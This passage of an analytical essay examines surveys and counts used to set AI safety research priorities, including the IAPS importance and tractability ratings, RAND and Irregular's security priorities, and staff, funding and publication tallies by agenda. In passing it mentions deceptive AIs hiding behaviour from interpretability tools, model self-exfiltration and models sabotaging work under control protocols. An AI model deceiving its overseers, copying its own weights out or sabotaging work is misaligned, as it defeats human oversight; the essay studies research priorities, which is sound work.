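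CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares the answers of the 14 researchers in the July 2026 polls with those of people who voted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Among the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. The researchers were divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One thought such AIs would succeed only if developers put strong pressure on them in training or gave them a lot of control over it, for example by letting them train their successors. Another expected an arms race between the tools and the models.

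If the forum voters are right, Hubinger's main argument for interpretability is doubtful, because he wanted these tools to rule out deception. But neither group is a good sample of alignment researchers. The 15 polls drew 1,444 votes, about 96 each, from people who chose to take part. A commenter counted about half of the 14 researchers as working mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way. One reader also complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how he defined the polls' terms.

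Researchers can doubt interpretability tools and still rate interpretability research highly. McLean lists several uses that do not depend on catching an AI trying to hide something, such as finding out what went wrong after an accident. Someone who expects today's tools to fail might even want to spend more on developing better ones.

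## Rating importance and tractability separately

A researcher who calls an agenda promising may mean that success would matter a great deal, that success is within reach, or both. For the 2025 IAPS survey, O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. Respondents rated each area they knew separately on importance and on tractability, which is how readily more work would bring progress. Saeri and colleagues ranked risks only by perceived danger and left tractability for later research.

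Respondents first chose the categories that matched their expertise. Each category took about ten minutes. They read a short description of every area in those categories and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about it. The importance statement was that work in the area would significantly reduce the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million over two years would lead to measurable progress. Respondents could also answer "don't know" or skip an area.

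The 53 respondents assessed about ten areas each, an average of about five assessments per area. The team left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question. It ranked the other 76 by promise score, the mean importance rating multiplied by the mean tractability rating. The highest possible score is 25, and an area that everyone rated "neutral" on both questions would score 9.

The 29 areas include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. They are unranked because too few people rated them, so the lack of a rank doesn't mean respondents thought poorly of them.

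### Evaluation above theory

| Place | Area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of how well models can deceive, scheme, persuade people and recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
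| 4 | Tools for monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues classed nine of their 15 top-ranked areas as evaluation, detection or monitoring. The four areas on the theory of deep learning ranked 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th, but each had only three ratings per question. Because respondents chose whole categories to rate, the same three people probably gave all of these ratings.

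Two categories with more raters give better evidence. The five areas in the science of AI evaluation had 14 to 16 ratings each, ranked between 6th and 25th, and had an average promise score of 16.5. The six areas in theoretical foundations and provable safety had 10 to 12 ratings each, ranked between 45th and 72nd, and averaged 10.7. The people who rated theory had chosen it as a subject they knew, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the low scores. They disagreed with one another, though, and ratings for building verifiable AI systems varied more than those for any other area.

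The results for interpretability were mixed, although AE Studio's respondents had rated it near the top. Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable came 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network that perform particular functions, came 60th. Respondents asked about interpretability as a whole cannot make this distinction.

All six areas on interactions between multiple AI agents were in the top 18. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign of growing concern about multi-agent systems. But each area had only four to seven ratings per question, and a few enthusiasts who chose the category could have raised the scores of all six.

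### How much one rating matters

All three people who rated the importance of the top-ranked area gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the area would have scored 19.83 instead of 21.25 and ranked third. If one of the four tractability ratings had also been a point lower, it would have scored 18.67 and ranked fifth.

A single rating has less effect on the score of an area with more raters. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in AI models, which came sixth with a score of 18.59. Lowering one of their importance ratings by a point would reduce the score to 18.33 and move the area down one place. But if the 16 people were a random sample of specialists, and their ratings on the two questions were unrelated, a 95% interval for the score would still run from about 17 to 20, which covers every score from fourth place to 15th.

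A study of health research gives some idea of how many raters a stable ranking needs. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) repeatedly drew random samples from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health, and compared each sample's 20 highest-ranked ideas with the full group's. The two lists typically shared 12 ideas when the sample had 15 experts and 15 ideas when it had 55, and larger samples brought little further improvement. The health experts used a simpler scale and judged every idea on five criteria, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. But no area in the IAPS survey had more than 16 ratings per question, and 29 of the 76 ranked areas had only three or four ratings of importance.

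Two areas in the published top 15 also don't meet O'Brien and colleagues' stated requirement of averaging at least 4 on both questions. On tractability, safety in multi-agent interactions averaged 3.86, and understanding the mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning averaged 3.50. Exactly 15 areas meet the requirement, and those in 16th and 19th place should have replaced these two. They are research on transparency and communication between agents, and on aligning AI with several value systems at once.

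The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The published list contains the 15 areas with the highest promise scores, so the team may have forgotten to apply the rule to the final table. The paper's text ranks evaluation methodology 12th, which would be correct without the two ineligible areas, but the table ranks it 14th. As of January 2026, O'Brien and colleagues had posted only the original version of the paper, dated 27 May 2025.

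### Important but hard to advance

Multiplying the two ratings gives a low place to some areas that respondents considered very important.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
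| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |

Access control limits who and what can reach a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It would tie for third on importance alone, but it ranks 44th by promise score. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding information that a model contains but does not reveal in its answers. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

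O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, which could explain a low tractability rating, but respondents could have had other reasons. One might think that nobody knows how to solve the problem at any price. Another might think that $100 million would solve it but $10 million would achieve little. A third might think that companies already spend so much on it that another $10 million would make no difference. A government could reasonably fund the area if the second respondent is right, but not if the first or third is, and the ratings don't show which of these views a respondent holds.

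Research on the mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning is in both the published top 15 and the team's table of important but difficult areas. It ranked 12th despite its low tractability rating, with an importance rating of 5.00.

### What the definitions favour

The tractability statement refers to measurable progress within two years. Evaluation researchers can show such progress by producing a new test, whereas a theorist may work on a proof for two years without producing a result. This gives evaluation an advantage regardless of how much either field would eventually reduce the risk.

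The importance statement assumes that someone implements the solutions. A test for dangerous capabilities prevents harm only if a developer or regulator acts on the result. A respondent could therefore give evaluations a 5 while doubting that companies would hold back a model that failed the test. The same assumption favors other fields in the ratings, since companies may decline to adopt a safer training method.

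The threshold for severe harm favors research on smaller, more likely disasters. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a cyberattack that causes $10 billion in damage, and a 2% chance of human extinction. Halving the first risk lowers the chance of severe harm by up to 20 percentage points, while halving the second lowers it by no more than one. A respondent who takes the wording literally should rate research on the first as more important, even if they consider extinction far worse. O'Brien and colleagues chose the threshold so that experts from different backgrounds could use it, and compared it with the numerical safety goals of nuclear regulators. Someone who works on AI mainly to prevent extinction would need a different importance rating.

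The promise score also treats levels of agreement as amounts of benefit. A respondent who strongly agrees that two areas would significantly reduce the risk gives both a 5, even if they think one would reduce it ten times as much as the other.

In their summary of the survey, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with less than $10 million support scalable oversight tools, dangerous-capability evaluations and multi-agent research. The five areas in the scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd and 69th. The scalable oversight recommendation fits the results only if it refers to monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth but belongs to a different category.

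### Rating one's own field

Respondents read on the survey's opening page that the results would help guide funders. People who rated their own specialty therefore had a financial reason to score it highly. They may also have chosen that specialty because they already thought it important and tractable.

O'Brien and colleagues knew about this problem and hoped their design would reduce it by making the bias more uniform. If everyone rates their own field, specialists' enthusiasm should raise the ratings of every area instead of only some. The team also thought the list was too long for anyone to judge all of it competently.

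This works only if specialists in every field inflate their ratings by similar amounts. Two areas that both deserve a 3 on each question should each have a promise score of 9. If specialists in both areas add a point to each rating, both areas score 16 and remain tied. If specialists in one area add a point and those in the other add half a point, the scores are 16 and 12.25. In the real ranking, a difference of that size separates 19th place from 51st. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can measure how much the inflation varied.

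Studies of peer review show that the alternative has drawbacks too. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined how reviewers judged grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so choosing only impartial reviewers could have led to worse decisions.

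The bias may not always favour the reviewer's field. *When the Experts Are Biased*, a Kellogg Insight article about Li's research, notes that scientists tend to like their own fields and may gain when similar work gets funding, but that experts can also be biased against particular people or agendas. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a 2016 study in which the harshest reviews often came from the people who knew a field best. The low ratings for theory in the IAPS survey could reflect similar severity, though disappointing progress would explain them equally well.

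Self-selection also weakens one of the survey's main claims. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues called a strong signal for funders. But people who devote their careers to a subject will usually think at least one part of it deserves $10 million.

### Irregular's priorities in AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also separated importance from practicality, but combined them differently. The study, by the research organisation RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, covers protecting AI systems from theft and attack and using security methods to contain AI agents that might cause harm.

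At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts later rated the effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating the people involved. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing efforts. The team calculated cost-effectiveness as:

importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

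The last term divides a project's value equally among all the efforts working on it. If one effort already exists, a new one gets half the credit. The split ignores size, so a large government programme counts the same as a much smaller one.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
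| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Security audit protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert simulated attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Hub of security documents and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) rated the deterrence strategy the most important project and the resource hub the most cost-effective. The hub scored about 13 times as high as the strategy on cost-effectiveness but less than a fifth as high on importance. Audit protocols were the only project in the top ten on both measures, but the published list of cost-effective priorities omits them because the team had already included them under importance. The paper explains that the most cost-effective projects are mostly basic shared tools, while many of the most important need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

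A funder's budget determines which list is more useful. Suppose a hub costs $1 million and prevents one unit of harm, and a deterrence strategy costs $100 million and prevents 20 units. The hub prevents five times as much harm per dollar, so someone with $1 million should build it. A government with $200 million can pay for both, and a second hub would add little.

These rankings are even more sensitive to individual answers than the IAPS ranking. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in their scoring guide, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The published mean and standard deviation for the resource hub show that 12 people rated it and only one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, ranking it 11th at best. The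 deterrence strategy had nine raters, and lowering one of their 5s to a 4 would have moved it from first to seventh in importance.

Irregular has a financial interest in the results. It sells simulated attacks, security assessments and audits, and two of the three most cost-effective projects would set standards for such services. The company's researchers helped design the study, though outside experts rated the projects' importance and effort. Gekker and colleagues disclosed these interests, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could have favoured the company.

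Raters in both studies judged confidential computing to be important but difficult. It uses protected hardware to keep a model's weights and data secret while the model runs. In the IAPS survey, it was rated 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. In Irregular's study, it ranked fourth in importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of the 20 projects with published figures. Both groups of raters were small, but they reached the same judgment using different definitions of practicality.

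## Where researchers want more or less effort

The IAPS raters judged whether another $10 million would bring progress in an area, but not whether the area already had enough money. At the February 2026 Summit, the organisers asked whether the community working on existential risks should give particular problems more or fewer resources than it does now. To answer, respondents needed an opinion about how the community currently divides its effort.

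### What "less" can mean

Someone can answer "less" without doubting the threat at all, as three made-up researchers show:

| | Misalignment's share of the risk | Share of effort it should get | Share she thinks it gets | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% | 80% | Less |
| Second | 60% | 80% | 80% | No change |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 10% | More |

The third researcher worries least about misalignment but is the only one who wants more work on it. The first two agree on how dangerous misalignment is, but the second may think that money spent on it does more good than money spent on other risks.

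A simple model shows why the first researcher would move money away from misalignment. Suppose each doubling of effort on a risk brings the same amount of progress, and the value of that progress is proportional to the size of the risk. The value of the next dollar spent on a risk is then proportional to its share of the total risk divided by its share of the effort. This is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75, for misalignment and 40 ÷ 20, or 2, for everything else, so the next dollar does about 2.7 times as much good elsewhere. The two values are equal when misalignment gets 60% of the effort.

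Real problems may not follow this pattern, because a neglected risk may have no workable research direction, and more money would then achieve little. When the Effective Altruism Forum planned a week of debate for March 2025, *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* told participants that they had to take tractability into account because the question was about the margin. It asked them to consider where the next talented person or funder with no preference between the options would do the most good.

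In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked both kinds of question in one survey. They invited 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. They asked what percentage of the effective altruism community's resources should go to AI safety over the next year or two, supposing the current figure was 30%. Answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%.

Because everyone started from 30%, an answer of 50% meant more effort and 25% meant less. One respondent suggested 25% because they were unenthusiastic about what extra resources were achieving, but then wondered whether better uses for the money would justify going above 30%. The Summit question had no baseline, so two attendees who favoured the same share for misalignment could have given opposite answers if they disagreed about how much it was already getting.

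### The Summit results

These are the mean ratings on the Summit's scale from −2 to +2.

| Category | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

"Better futures" is work on how good the future will be if humanity survives. The clearest result was for human takeover. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more or much more effort on it, though some had read popular memos arguing for this before they answered.

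The result for misaligned AI is much less certain. The mean of −0.14 among 59 people would have been zero if eight of them had each answered one step higher. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, a 95% interval for the mean would run from roughly −0.4 to +0.1. An interval of the same width around +0.78 would be well above zero.

The mean also combines two groups with different views. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The median date was 2033, so at most 29 people were in the first group. If it had 29 people and averaged +0.2, for example, the other 30 would have averaged about −0.46.

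None of the comments the organisers published explains this split. People who expect AGI soon may feel that alignment research has little time left, while those who expect it later may count on companies, or on AI systems themselves, to do more of the work. In their memos, some attendees thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable systems. An attendee with the first view could answer "less" because the problem looked smaller, not because too many people were working on it.

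The question also covered only the community that works on existential risks. An attendee could want governments and AI companies to spend far more on alignment while wanting this small community to work on something those institutions ignore. The result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which 72% of machine-learning authors wanted society as a whole to prioritise safety research more.

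### A fixed budget or a growing one

Jan, the commenter who criticised the Summit's guest list, was not surprised that attendees leaned against misalignment work, partly because he found the question confusing. He guessed that some attendees had voted to increase everything, while others had assumed that total effort was fixed and that increasing one category meant cutting another.

The meaning of the −0.14 rating depends on whether total funding is fixed. If it is, answering "less" means choosing where the money for other work should come from, and misalignment is an obvious candidate if attendees believe it already gets the most. The rating then shows only that they considered the next dollar slightly more useful elsewhere. If the total can grow, other work can expand without cuts to misalignment. Answering "less" would then suggest that some current misalignment work is not worth its cost,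 a surprising opinion among people whose median probability of catastrophe was 25%.

A mixture of the two readings could also produce the overall mean of −0.14. This would happen if 30 attendees assumed a growing total and favoured an increase for misalignment, with an average of +0.5, while the other 29 averaged about −0.8.

At least one attendee thought every category deserved much more support, but deliberately avoided the growth reading and answered mainly according to which categories seemed most neglected. Someone else with the same opinions could have answered "much more" for every category.

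The three published means add up to +1.15, which could happen even if most attendees assumed a fixed total, because the scale measures changes in words, not dollars. Moving $10 million from a $100 million field to a $10 million field, for example, doubles the small field and cuts the large one by a tenth. An attendee might describe that as "much more" for one and "less" for the other, a total of +1 with no new money.

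Justen and colleagues tried to limit this problem in 2023, when they asked which groups AI safety outreach should target more or less. They requested no more than four answers of "much more" to discourage respondents from wanting more of everything. They later explained that "less" meant the effort should go elsewhere, but they thought some respondents might have taken it to mean the outreach was harmful. Respondents thought the field most needed more information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning.

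Another solution is to compare two fields directly, so that respondents cannot ask for more of both. In their July 2026 polls, Brazilek and colleagues asked whether work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) was more important at the margin than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, their panel of 14 researchers averaged +1.2, while forum voters averaged −1.2, according to CaML.

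The panel had only 14 members, and their answers had a standard deviation of 3.2. A 95% interval for the mean would therefore run from about −0.6 to +3, so the panel may not have leaned either way. Many members also worked on s-risks or closely related subjects. The direct comparison avoids the confusion over budgets, but it doesn't show how much money should move or whether respondents would rather take it from a third field.

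### Respondents' reasons

The most explicit reason for wanting more effort in an area was that it was neglected. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens's review of projects that deserve more attention, focuses on policy advocacy over technical safety research, mainly because he considered advocacy much more neglected.

People can agree on how much work is being done in a field and still disagree about whether it is neglected. When CaML asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, some respondents compared the attention the subject gets with the number of animals that might suffer. Others compared it with how much ordinary people care, and concluded that the community already gives the subject unusually high priority. An attendee who answered "more" because a field seemed neglected could have been making either comparison.

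One Summit attendee wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it in the near term. The attendee thought an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies, and wanted the community to concentrate on that danger instead. If the agencies failed to deal with bioterrorism, this shift would leave nobody handling that risk.

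Another attendee chose "more" for human takeover because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand than other AI risks. Governments are more likely to act on a danger they understand. The attendee also wanted more work on digital sentience (whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally) because it seemed the most confused of the remaining subjects.

The categories caused some difficulty. One attendee considered digital sentience part of better futures, so people who cared about it could have raised either rating or both. Another would have added a category for slowing or pausing AI development and rated it "much more", because they thought the alternatives too fragile, though they accepted that a pause would be hard to achieve. Attendees who agreed had no obvious place to record that view, and might have counted a pause as work against misaligned AI or left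 it out.

One kind of work can also serve several categories. A commenter on *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* pointed out that preventing an AI takeover might be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the future if humanity survives. The commenter compared this to avoiding a serious car crash, which prevents both deaths and injuries that would make people's lives worse. An attendee who holds this view might have raised their rating for better futures because of the same projects that another attendee would count as work on misalignment.

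Others in that discussion doubted that people could settle the choice in the abstract. One suggested spending most of the effort on identifying the best ways to improve a future in which humanity survives, and arguing about their value. The organiser of the debate agreed, and said a major consideration was whether any such project was as reliably valuable as reducing the risk of extinction. The Summit's +0.51 doesn't answer this question, because attendees could support better futures as a category without having a particular project in mind.

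### Which kinds of work

The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources. Attendees could choose up to three of 14, and 58 people answered. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China–US relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

If every attendee had used all three choices, the average sub-field would have received votes from 21% of them, so technical research did somewhat worse than average. The three-choice limit forced attendees to leave out most sub-fields, whatever they assumed about the total budget. The votes therefore don't distinguish attendees who would have ranked technical research fourth from those who would have cut it.

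Respondents could rank technical research low and still support work on misaligned AI. Someone who fears misalignment above all might choose policy or China–US relations in the hope of a slowdown that gives researchers more time. The low ranking is also consistent with the high ratings for evaluations in the AE Studio and IAPS surveys, where respondents compared technical agendas with one another and could not choose advocacy instead.

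One attendee based their choices on the possibility of a crisis that falls short of an existential catastrophe but alarms the world. They expected society's response to depend heavily on what people had prepared beforehand, and thought a small community could have a large influence at that stage. Another attendee thought information security, biosecurity and nuclear security were the ways to avoid a takeover.

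A third attendee found the question hard to answer without knowing who would give the money and how. They wanted to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations and bring in others from their networks. They thought most existing AI safety fellowships serve as internships for the AI companies, which was fine but not enough. In their memos, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than funding, so a sub-field might need new leaders before it could use a larger budget well.

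Many of the experts who answered Justen and colleagues' 2023 survey had also wanted more senior people with recognised expertise, including policymakers and established machine-learning researchers. Some listed too much funding among the field's problems. The answers suggest that the preference for experienced people is not new, but they are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran both the survey and the Summit, and its staff warned that the survey results mainly reflected the views of experts they already knew well.

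### Goals for AI governance

"Policy and governance" was one of 14 choices at the Summit, so a vote for it doesn't show which policies the attendee wanted people to work on. Rethink Priorities had asked the 107 respondents to its 2022 survey about 53 possible intermediate goals within this subject.

An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. The questionnaire gave an example from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 goals and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", the overall plan by which they thought humanity could manage advanced AI and reach a good long-term outcome.

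The Summit question asked for a comparison with current spending, but this one did not. A respondent could therefore welcome funding for a goal that already had plenty, or for all 53 goals. High ratings would show which goals respondents considered worth funding, but not which should get additional money first.

The ratings are in the folder covered by Rethink Priorities' sharing policy, and readers originally had to request access. In July 2023 one of the survey's two organisers opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because it had reached its limit on individual users.

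Rethink Priorities ran the survey because it thought uncertainty about strategy was holding back AI governance. A critic in an online discussion of such research agreed that working out which intermediate goals to pursue would be valuable, but did not think a survey was the way to do it. The critic thought people should start from the final outcome they want and reason carefully backwards. The survey partly addressed this by asking respondents for an overall plan, in the question about theories of victory, as well as their opinions of separate goals. But a respondent could rate 53 goals quickly without checking whether each one contributed to that plan.

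The list may be useful even to someone who gives the ratings little weight. One reader new to AI governance valued it as a collection of ideas and was struck by how many different things people could work on. One of the organisers replied, recommending the report as a second-level introduction to AI strategy but noting that the survey predated the release of ChatGPT and the political opportunities that followed. He expected later readers to notice some odd omissions, and suggested that Rethink Priorities might run an updated survey in a year or two.

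## How the field's effort is counted

Summit attendees who asked for more or less work on a problem had to rely on their own impression of how much was already being done. Counting people, money or publications gives firmer figures, but each count has gaps.

A headcount of safety organisations leaves out researchers elsewhere who split their time between safety and other work. Funding totals include the grants that philanthropists announce but leave out AI companies' safety budgets, which are unpublished. A count of publications gives a blog post written in a weekend the same weight as a paper that took a large team a year.

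### People

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Two people who each spend half their working week on safety count as one FTE.

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on safety. His technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The curve that best fits his data rises by 21% a year. Projecting that rate forward gives about 730 technical FTEs by September 2026.

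Some of the apparent doubling since 2022 probably comes from a more thorough search. At 21% growth a year, 604 FTEs in 2025 would correspond to about 340 in 2022, not 300.

Readers who knew particular organisations found that McAleese's counts were too low for some and too high for others. He counted 10 technical FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one researcher put the number at about 18. He counted 25 non-technical FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. His list omits AE Studio, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of research, includes an estimate of 15 FTEs for AE Studio's approaches.

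The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also objected that the figure covered only people at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. The figure leaves out academics who do safety research without calling it that, as well as many Chinese groups. If 200 university researchers each spent a quarter of their time on safety, they would add 50 FTEs, as many as McAleese counted on the technical side of the UK's AI Security Institute.

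Training programmes are also hard to count. McAleese lists MATS at 20 FTEs, but it trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. If each trainee stayed for three months, the trainees alone would account for more than 25 FTEs.

### Money

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of philanthropic funders, lists totals for 2025 and expectations for 2026. The 2025 totals add up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million.

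The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, more than three times as much. It includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Another $250 million would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

These figures are rough, and the methods behind them vary. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, so the bulletin's compiler doubled that to estimate the full year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on its plan to give $1 billion across all causes. Coefficient Giving's $400 million covers only its public grants. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another, which then grants it again. The compiler thinks this hardly affects the overall picture.

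The bulletin does not cover government institutes, which are large employers in the field. McAleese counted 75 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These three make up about an eighth of the total in his two lists.

Dividing the money by agenda is much harder. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* covers only Open Philanthropy's grants for part of 2024. The analyst spent a few hours sorting them, mostly going by their names. Technical grants up to October that year came to $28 million, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Technical grants for everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

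This fall doesn't necessarily mean Open Philanthropy had lost interest in other agendas. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote in a forum discussion that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work over the previous year or two, and that his team found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding when it looked for opportunities it was missing. The 2024 split is probably out of date, because in 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a broader call for technical research, covering safety techniques for AI agents near human level and techniques that might still work for superintelligence.

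### Publications

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams searched company websites and a large preprint server for papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 and put each in the category that fitted it best.

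Better use of human feedback in training was the largest category, with 31 papers. Mechanistic interpretability had 19, robustness (making systems behave well on unusual inputs) had 10, and safety evaluations had nine.

These numbers depend on the search rules. A paper that was not on a company's website counted only if its first author worked at one of the three companies and its title contained certain safety terms. Company researchers who helped with a university-led paper could therefore go uncounted. The first version also missed relevant papers because of an error in the team's code, and the team published a corrected version in September 2024.

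Arb Research's review covers the whole technical field, and its first edition supplied the categories for AE Studio's 2024 survey. For the year to 30 November 2025, Arb collected about 3,300 links, including every paper in the preprint archive with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. It used language models for a first sort, then went through them by hand and kept roughly 800 links. The review includes blog posts but leaves out policy, misuse and security.

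The previous year's review had about 300 links. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have added about 60 links. Most of the increase must therefore have another cause, and Arb Research says it looked harder this time. Comparing totals from different years would greatly exaggerate the growth in research.

Neither publication count includes AI papers on other subjects, so neither can be used to work out what share of AI research concerns safety. Both can also undercount work that companies publish in forms other than papers. According to Arb Research, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, 60-page documents about its models. A count of papers either leaves out a system card or includes it as a single item.

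### The counts by agenda

The staff figures in this table are totals for the active organisations McAleese placed in each category. The fourth column adds up Arb Research's lists, in which the same paper can appear under several agendas.

| Agenda | Staff, September 2025 (FTEs) | Papers from three AI companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Papers and posts, year to November 2025 | Open Philanthropy's technical grants, 2024 up to October |
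|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 100 | 9 | 183 | About $19 million |
| Interpretability | 122 | 19 | 202 | No separate figure |
| Theory and provably safe design | 13 | 2 | 70 | No separate figure |
| Multi-agent safety | 11 | 0 | 24 | No separate figure |
| Control | 11 | 0 | 22 | No separate figure |

Control means getting useful work out of an AI system while assuming that it may try to sabotage that work.

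The staff column omits more than half of the 604 technical FTEs. The largest group, 190 FTEs, is in a miscellaneous category that includes all of Google DeepMind's safety researchers, and another 82 are in a broad category for language model safety.

McAleese gave each organisation only one category, so a single decision can change how the categories rank by staff. He put all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, but Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of which is called Interpretability. If 23 of the 40 belonged elsewhere, interpretability would fall to 99 FTEs, fewer than evaluations.

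Publication counts also depend on which work each category includes. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 183 entries under evaluations, of which 57 concern red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Treating red-teaming as a separate agenda would leave 126 entries under evaluations.

### How the measure changes the ranking

In the table, evaluations rank first by grants but second by both staff and publications. The choice of measure may not explain this difference, because the columns cover different years and come from people who defined the agendas differently. Arb Research's estimates for two other agendas avoid this problem because the same team assessed both staff and publications for the same year.

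| Agenda | Estimated staff (FTEs) | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | More than 100 | 6 |
| Control | 5 to 50 | 22 |

Safeguards are filters and monitors that developers place around a finished model to block attacks and harmful answers. At least twice as many people work on safeguards as on control, but control has nearly four times as many publications.

Most of the big AI companies fund work on safeguards, and much of it may never become a paper. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing some kinds of robustness research could teach attackers how to defeat a company's defences. The papers that do appear can also take a lot of work. One of the six, on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming in its title. Some of the 22 items on control take much less work, such as blog posts sketching how a developer might argue that its precautions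 are good enough.

A funder could conclude from publications alone that few people work on safeguards, or miss how much researchers have published on control by looking only at staff. The estimates are too rough to compare output per person precisely, because the top of the range for control is ten times the bottom.

### Inside the large companies

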